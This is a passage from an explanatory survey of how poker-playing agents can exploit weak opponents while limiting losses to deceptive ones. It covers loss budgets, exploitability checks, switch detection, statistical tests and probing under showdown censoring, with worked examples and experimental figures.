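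| 100-hand feint | Cost to the human (pots) | Most he can win back | Best net result | Net result against an unprotected agent that watches first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff with everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Never bluff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 or more |
| Play backwards | 74 | 25 | −49 | 0 |

The human would lose less by playing backwards for fewer hands, but he still wouldn't profit. The agent credits itself with only half of what each mistake costs him, so he always finishes behind by at least half the cost of his deliberate mistakes. He may come closer to breaking even in other games, but the proof rules out a profit in any of them.

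The budget also limits the damage from the folding trap, in which an agent that folds to every bet never sees the cards that would correct its model. Each time the safe agent folds to a bet under this strategy, its budget falls by 0.25 pots, whether or not it sees the cards. With 5 pots saved, it can fold to 20 bets in a row before it has to go back to calling half of them.

### Real weaknesses that the agent ignores

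Some players really do bluff with every worthless hand, and an agent that is safe against free feints gains nothing from them, however many bluffs it sees. An agent that called all their bets would gain 0.25 pots per hand, or 250 pots over 1,000 hands. The safe agent can't treat these players differently from a deceiver who has not switched yet, because their play so far is identical.

The agent gives up less with this defence if the player also makes an occasional mistake that is a gift. Suppose he bluffs with every worthless hand and checks one unbeatable hand in ten. The checks alone are worth only 0.025 pots per hand to the agent, but each one lets it start calling every bet, and every bluff it catches adds to its budget. The budget will probably run out a few times, but after about 150 hands on average the agent can call every bet for the rest of the match. It then gains 0.30 pots per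 hand, twelve times the value of the checks alone.

Weak hold'em programs give gifts. In the experiments by Johanson and colleagues, a near-equilibrium program won 0.093 small bets per hand from the program A60 and 0.041 from A80. If the game value is 0, those winnings must come from gifts. The restricted responses in the same experiments risked about 0.1 small bets per hand. A60's gifts would nearly cover that risk on every hand, and A80's would cover it on about two hands in five. The agent could prove only some of these gifts, so its initial budget would be smaller, but successful exploitation would add to it.

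An agent can also accept a small loss to respond to weaknesses that are not gifts. McCracken and Bowling's Safe Policy Selection algorithm uses a similar running budget but adds a shrinking allowance each round, such as β/t in round t. If β is 0.1 pots, the allowances add up to about 0.75 pots over 1,000 rounds. By the same reasoning as the proof above, a deceiver could win at most about that much. The agent therefore gives up its guarantee of the full game value in a finite match, but its average per round still approaches that value in the long run.

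### When the fallback is only approximately right

The 2015 algorithms need at least one exact equilibrium strategy. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so programs have to solve a simplified version and translate the solution to the full game. As a result, they can't guarantee the exact game value even if they never adapt.

Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the game value v in the budget with v′, the fallback strategy's average result against its worst possible opponent. The agent guarantees itself v′ over the match and adds any winnings above that to its budget, after the same pessimistic accounting. They call this prime-safety. Unlike the Adaptation Safety standard of Ge and colleagues, it allows the agent to be more exploitable than the fallback on hands where it has enough budget.

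Suppose the agent's fallback in the single-bet game is again to call 60% of bets, which makes it exploitable by 0.05 pots per hand. The human now loses 0.2 pots on average with each bluff, so bluffing with every worthless hand counts as a gift and the agent reacts to it. A deceiver can win back what he gave away, plus up to 0.05 pots per hand from the fallback's flaw. If he knew about the flaw, he could have exploited it without a feint.

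In the six-card tests, Jeary and Turrini also used a fallback translated from a three-card game. Its worst-case result was −0.098 antes per hand instead of −0.061.

| Fallback and method | Random opponent | Opponent who switches |
|---|---|---|
| Near-exact, fixed | 0.141 | −0.041 |
| Near-exact, Risk What You've Won | 0.270 | −0.035 |
| From three cards, fixed | 0.036 | −0.085 |
| From three cards, Risk What You've Won | 0.481 | −0.047 |

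The figures are antes per hand. The agent with the worse fallback won far more from the random opponent once it began to adapt, probably because it guarantees itself less. Its budget grows whenever an opponent fails to punish its flaws fully, so it can risk more on exploitation. An agent with an exact equilibrium strategy could also win more from weak players by accepting a lower guarantee, but it would then be open again to feints that cost the opponent nothing.

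The extension still requires the agent to calculate the worst case for each strategy it considers. Jeary and Turrini did this in games with six cards or four bet sizes. They think it is feasible in no-limit hold'em, if the hardware can handle it alongside the program's other calculations, but they did not try it there. If the calculation misses some of the ways an opponent could exploit a strategy, the agent will risk more than it has earned, and a deceiver who finds one of those ways can end up ahead.

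## Checking a counter-strategy before playing it and noticing a switch

Caps and gift-based budgets limit an agent's losses by constraining how it computes its counter-strategy. An agent can also compute a counter-strategy first, calculate how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and play it only if that amount is small enough. Another safeguard is to watch for signs that the opponent has changed strategy. Calculating the possible loss beforehand protects much better against feints than watching for a change, but the calculation is exact only in games far smaller than Texas hold'em.

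### From observed play to a checked strategy

In July 2026, Boning Li and Longbo Huang described an agent called CS-RNR (confidence-scheduled restricted responses) in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*. They tested it mainly in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with a six-card deck. The agent starts each match with a near-equilibrium strategy.

1. Count the opponent's actions in 12 groups of similar situations, such as holding a king and facing a raise in the first round. If a card stays hidden, divide the observation among the cards the opponent could have held.
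2. Put a confidence interval around the frequency of each action. Flag an action only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium frequency.
3. Build a cautious model that assumes the smallest deviation the interval allows. If the equilibrium strategy folds 30% of the time and the interval runs from 50% to 70%, the model adds 20 points of folding. Everywhere else, the model plays equilibrium.
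4. Compute restricted responses to this model, trying values of p between 0 and 0.9. (A restricted response assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free.)
5. Calculate each candidate's exploitability exactly, by finding the best response to it in the full game. Discard the candidate if the result is above a budget of 0.15 chips per hand.

The agent then plays the accepted strategy unchanged until its next review. In an 800-hand match, the reviews come after hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640. The intervals are wide enough that, if the opponent's strategy never changes, the chance of a false alarm during the whole match is at most 5%.

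The safety guarantee follows directly from the last step. If a perfect opponent can win at most 0.15 chips per hand above the game value, so can any other opponent, including one who knows the agent's strategy and chose what it would learn. The calculation doesn't use the opponent model, so a false model can reduce the agent's profit but can't raise its expected loss above the budget. (The game value in the calculation is itself a close approximation, which adds a small error.)

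Measuring the finished strategy matters because two similar-looking blends can carry very different risks. Li and Huang also tested an agent that flipped a coin before each hand and played either equilibrium or a full best response to the cautious model. Its exploitability reached 2.04 chips per hand, compared with about 0.15 for a restricted response to the same model with p at ½. A best response to a model close to equilibrium always chooses one action, even where another is almost as good, and the coin-flipping agent plays this way half the time.

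### The decoy test

Li and Huang wrote three opponents that change their play during the match, and ran each for 800 hands with five random seeds. One computed a perfect reply every time the agent changed its strategy. Another, a decoy, showed a strong false tendency until the agent adapted, then played a best response. They also ran a version of the agent with the same confidence intervals but no exploitability budget. The table gives the agent's average loss in chips per hand.

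| Opponent | With the budget | Without the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Best response on every hand | 0.014 | 1.79 |
| Decoy, then best response | 0.009 | 1.25 |

Over 800 hands, the decoy therefore won about 7 chips from the checked agent and about 1,000 from the unchecked one. The third opponent played equilibrium for 400 hands and then deviated strongly from it. The agent was slow to detect this and kept playing equilibrium. In a version of Leduc with ten cards, the unchecked agent lost 0.24 and 0.71 chips per hand in two such tests, while the checked agent lost less than 0.01 in both.

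The comparison overstates the effect of the check alone. The unchecked agent played full best responses instead of restricted ones, which caused part of its losses. In Li and Huang's main test, against weak opponents, an agent that always used a restricted response with p at ½ had an exploitability of at most 0.143 chips per hand without any check. With p at 0.7, exploitability rose to 0.248 in a smaller test. The check removes the need to guess which value of p will be safe.

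The decoys were also fairly crude. In these tests, the checked agent never adopted a strategy with an exploitability above 0.069, less than half of its budget. A deceiver who searched for the most effective false tendency might do better than 0.009 chips per hand, but still couldn't average more than 0.15, or 120 chips over the match.

### Why confirmation alone fails

A confidence interval protects the agent against mistaking luck for a habit, but not against a deceiver, who really has played the way the agent's model describes. The agent's mistake is to predict that he will keep playing that way.

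The single-bet game shows that a strong player feigning weakness has little trouble with an agent that confirms a weakness before exploiting it. In this game, the equilibrium strategy bluffs with half of the worthless hands. Suppose the agent sees the player's cards after every hand, uses Li and Huang's interval formula and review dates, and plays a full best response to any confirmed weakness.

The human bluffs with every worthless hand. By the review after hand 40, he has bluffed with about 20 of them, and the lower end of the interval for his bluffing rate is 51%, which is too close to 50% to count. By hand 80, he has bluffed with about 40, the lower end is 65%, and the agent begins to call every bet. He immediately stops bluffing and gains 0.25 pots on each of the 80 hands before the next review. The feint cost him nothing, so his total profit is 20 pots.

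With a budget of 0.15 pots, the agent would have rejected this counter-strategy, because calling every bet has an exploitability of 0.25 pots. It would have kept calling half the bets, and the human would have gained nothing.

Stricter confirmation could even favour deceivers over honest players, because a deceiver can exaggerate his weakness as much as he likes, and a large weakness takes fewer observations to confirm than the slight ones many honest players have. By the same formula, an agent needs about 860 observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%. It needs only 15 to confirm that an opponent always takes an action that has a one-third probability at equilibrium.

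### The price in profit and delay

Li and Huang's main test used 24 weak opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, and half deviated slightly from equilibrium almost everywhere. On a scale where equilibrium play scores 0, the checked agent gained 0.209 chips per hand in the last fifth of an 800-hand match. An agent that knew each opponent's strategy perfectly and ignored safety would have gained 1.169. The restricted response with p fixed at ½ gained 0.193, almost as much as the checked agent. This response averaged 0.370 against the opponents with glaring mistakes and only 0.017 against those with subtle ones.

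Subtle weaknesses take a long time to confirm because the evidence is spread across many situations. In 800 hands, the agent got only 40 to 155 observations for each group of situations, but confirming a modest deviation can require about 1,000. With intervals better suited to long matches, the agent adapted to one of the 12 opponents with subtle weaknesses within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

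An agent can fail to confirm even a large mistake by an opponent if the mistake rarely comes up. In the ten-card game, a perfect exploiter could have won about 1.3 chips per hand from each of three opponents. The agent won none of this in 800 hands because it saw too few examples of the situation in which they went wrong. It played equilibrium throughout, so it missed the profit but took on no extra risk.

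### Detecting a switch

CS-RNR keeps every count from the start of the match and does not check whether the opponent has changed, but other methods do. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes agents that compare two models of the opponent and start learning from scratch when the models differ by more than a threshold. DriftER detects a switch with high probability, but it assumes the opponent stays the same long enough to be learned. BPR+ detects a change when its own results get worse, which would be slow in poker because luck can hide a change in results for thousands of hands.

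Experiments in other games suggest how a deceiver would evade such detectors. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) found that detection became less accurate when opponents changed quickly, and that an opponent could change again before the agent had adjusted. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) describes a detector that tracks the gap between predicted and observed actions, giving older errors less weight. It reports that detection is hard when data is scarce or the opponent chooses evenly among actions.

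In the single-bet game, the agent can detect a switch very quickly if the feint was extreme. If it expects the human to bluff with every worthless hand and it sees his cards, the first worthless hand he checks proves its model wrong. That happens about two deals after the switch. He can make the switch less obvious by bluffing with only 90% of his worthless hands during the feint. Under the old model, the probability that he checks three worthless hands in a row is then one in a thousand, and three such hands take about six deals to appear. An agent that returned to equilibrium at that point would have lost about 1.5 pots.

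The human has to change his play by a minimum amount to profit from the switch. Against an agent that calls every bet, he does better than equilibrium play only if he bluffs with fewer than half of his worthless hands. But an agent that has been taught to fold doesn't see his cards, so it has to detect the switch from how often he bets.

### Testing whether the opponent plays equilibrium

In *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, Ganzfried (2023) proposes a test that the agent runs before it starts to exploit its opponent, instead of looking for a change in strategy. The agent plays equilibrium for an opening period and then tests whether its opponent is doing the same. If the opponent passes the test, the agent plays equilibrium for the rest of the match.

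The test has two parts. A chi-squared test compares the frequencies of the opponent's actions with the equilibrium frequencies. A runs test counts unbroken stretches of the same action to check whether each choice is independent of the last. A player who cycles through rock, paper and scissors matches the equilibrium frequencies but fails the runs test because he never makes the same throw twice in a row.

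Ganzfried applied the test to 500 people who had each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and 305 passed. Of the 195 who failed, 168 failed only the runs test. Passing is weak evidence of equilibrium play because 50 rounds is a small sample. The chi-squared part would miss about half of the players who throw rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

The test would stop an agent from taking risks against a strong player who doesn't hide his strength, but it doesn't protect against a feint. A deceiver wants the agent to start exploiting him, so he fails the test on purpose, and the procedure doesn't repeat the test after the opening period. Ganzfried also leaves games with hidden information, such as poker, for future work.

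### What forgetting gains and loses

An agent that forgets old hands recovers sooner after a switch, but a deceiver can also fool it again sooner. To compare the two effects in the single-bet game, suppose the agent sees all the cards and reviews its play every 50 hands. If the human bluffed with more than three quarters of the worthless hands on record, the agent calls every bet until the next review; otherwise it plays the equilibrium strategy.

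| Agent's memory | One feint of 500 hands before the agent begins to adapt | Repeated feints over 1,000 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Every hand | 50 | 62.5 |
| Last 50 hands | 12.5 | 125 |

The figures are the human's profit in pots, with average cards. After one long feint, the agent that remembers everything needs 200 hands to correct itself, while the forgetful agent needs 50. In the second case, the human feints whenever the agent plays equilibrium and exploits it whenever it calls everything. He can fool the forgetful agent in every second block of 50 hands. The agent that remembers everything has all his earlier switches on record, so he soon needs three blocks of feinting for each block of profit.

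No length of memory protects the agent against both plans. Capping its exploitability helps in every case. If the agent may call at most 60% of bets, all four figures fall to a fifth of their uncapped values.

### A budget for the whole session

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) combines a change detector with a limit on how much the agent may adapt over an entire session. The agent starts from a fixed near-equilibrium strategy. It compares the mix of the opponent's recent actions with the longer-term mix and returns to the fixed strategy when the difference passes a threshold.

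The agent also pays for every adapted decision out of a budget that it never refills. The price is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the single-bet game, an agent that calls with probability q instead of ½ pays

q × ln(2q) + (1 − q) × ln(2(1 − q))

Calling 60% of the time uses 0.02 of the budget per decision, and calling every time uses 0.69. A session budget of 0.04, one of the values in the paper, covers two decisions at 60%. The agent could instead spread it over the 50 or so bets that a human who never bluffs makes in 100 hands, and call 52% of them. This is the mistake that loses the most, and it loses only about 1 pot. The possible loss grows with the square root of the number of hands, so it reaches about 10 pots after 10,000 hands.

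The general guarantee is much weaker. Adapting can change the agent's expected result for the session by at most U × √(2B), where B is the budget and U is the most the agent could win or lose in the session. In standard Leduc, a player can lose 13 chips in a hand, so a budget of 0.04 guarantees only that the agent's expected result stays within about 3.7 chips per hand of its fixed strategy's. The budget measures how much the agent's play differs from that strategy, and Hu and colleagues measure exploitability separately.

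In one reported Leduc test, the agent faced an opponent that baited it and then switched. The agent needed about 12 hands after the switch to start outperforming its fixed strategy again, compared with 42 for an agent that counted actions. Across the main Leduc tests, removing the detector increased the average loss to the worst opponent from 0.013 to 0.036. Removing the session budget increased it to 0.051, while the gain against weak players rose only from 0.072 to 0.078.

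These opponents switched at a hand that Hu and colleagues had fixed in advance, whereas a human would wait until the agent had adjusted. The detector also uses only public actions. In the single-bet game, a human who bets only his worthless hands and then only his unbeatable ones bets half the time in both periods, so the detector can't detect the switch.

Another reason for caution is that the paper's list of experiments marks two small tests as "completed" but the evaluation that produced the figures above only as "reported". In a separate run of 840 Leduc hands, the trained agent's adaptation changed its winnings in just 2 of 96 groups of hands.

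### Seeing the hands that folds hide

Checks and detectors both work better when the agent sees its opponent's cards, and folds hide them. In the game with kings and jacks, an agent that counted only the jacks it saw underestimated how often its opponent bluffed. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, gives the formula behind this bias:

recorded rate = true rate × (chance of seeing the card after that action) / (overall chance of seeing the card)

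For the jacks, this is 83% × 25% / 37.5%, or 56%. As the agent sees more hands, it becomes more confident in the wrong number, and its confidence interval eventually shrinks enough to exclude the right one.

Guo's remedy, from August 2026, is for the agent to probe by deliberately steering some hands towards a showdown. It then works out the hidden folds by subtraction. Suppose an opponent holds a weak hand half the time, and the agent makes 1,000 final bets that he must call or fold. He should have had about 500 weak hands. If the agent saw him call with 200 of them, he must have folded about 300.

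Every probing strategy has to pass a check like Li and Huang's. The agent may use the strategy only if a perfect opponent could push the agent's result no more than a chosen limit below what its usual strategy guarantees. This restricts how often the agent can probe. If its usual strategy never reaches the situation it wants to observe, halving an already small limit doubles the number of hands it needs.

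In the single-bet game, a small allowance also keeps the agent out of the folding trap, just as a cap on exploitability does.

Guo tested the method on the last two betting rounds of a simplified hold'em game, with an allowance of 0.5 chips per hand. After a million hands against an opponent who folded too often on the final round, an agent that used only public actions could guarantee a gain of 0.485 chips per hand. An agent that also probed could guarantee 0.692, and it actually gained 0.810 out of a possible 0.828.

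A million hands is more than eight times the length of the match between Libratus and four professionals. The method also relies on the opponent's strategy staying fixed while the agent learns it, so a deceiver can still give the agent false evidence. The limit on losses doesn't require a fixed strategy, so it holds against a deceiver too.

### Why full-size no-limit poker resists exact checks

To calculate exploitability exactly, a program has to find the best reply in every situation the opponent could reach, considering every hand the agent might hold. Li and Huang's check takes about 3 milliseconds for Leduc, which has 288 situations that players can tell apart. Two-player no-limit hold'em has 10^161 decision points, so one check at the same speed per situation would take about 10^156 seconds.

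Often there is also no complete strategy to check. Some programs work out their play during the hand, and how exploitable they are depends on what they would have done in all the situations they didn't reach.

A program can check its strategy in a simplified game with only a few bet sizes, but the result may not hold for the sizes left out. Claudico's opponents could look for such gaps. In their simplified no-limit tests, Hu and colleagues used local best response, which searches for a good reply without trying to find the best one. It can prove that a strategy is exploitable by at least a certain amount, but a low figure may only mean that the search missed the best reply, so it can't provide the upper limit on the loss that a safety check needs. Li and Huang name an approximate check with a reliable limit as a central goal for future work.

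Exact checks are feasible for the end of a hand. Guo's tests included a final betting round with all 1,081 possible hands for each player and about 17,000 sequences of actions. Such a check covers only play from that point on, so it can't protect an agent from a feint aimed at its earlier decisions.

Claims of safety in the full game therefore need close reading. Yi and Yi (2025), in *Beyond Game Theory Optimal*, say their approach to no-limit hold'em adapts to opponents while maintaining "provable safety against counter-exploitation". They don't prove this, and their experiments don't test it. They measured how closely several programs agreed with a reference strategy in artificial situations, each described by a betting round, a chance of winning and a type of board.

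One program chose the same most likely action as the reference in every two-player situation. Another agreed 60% of the time, the same as a player acting at random. No program in these tests adapted to an opponent or faced one who tried to exploit it, and Yi and Yi report no exploitability figures for them.
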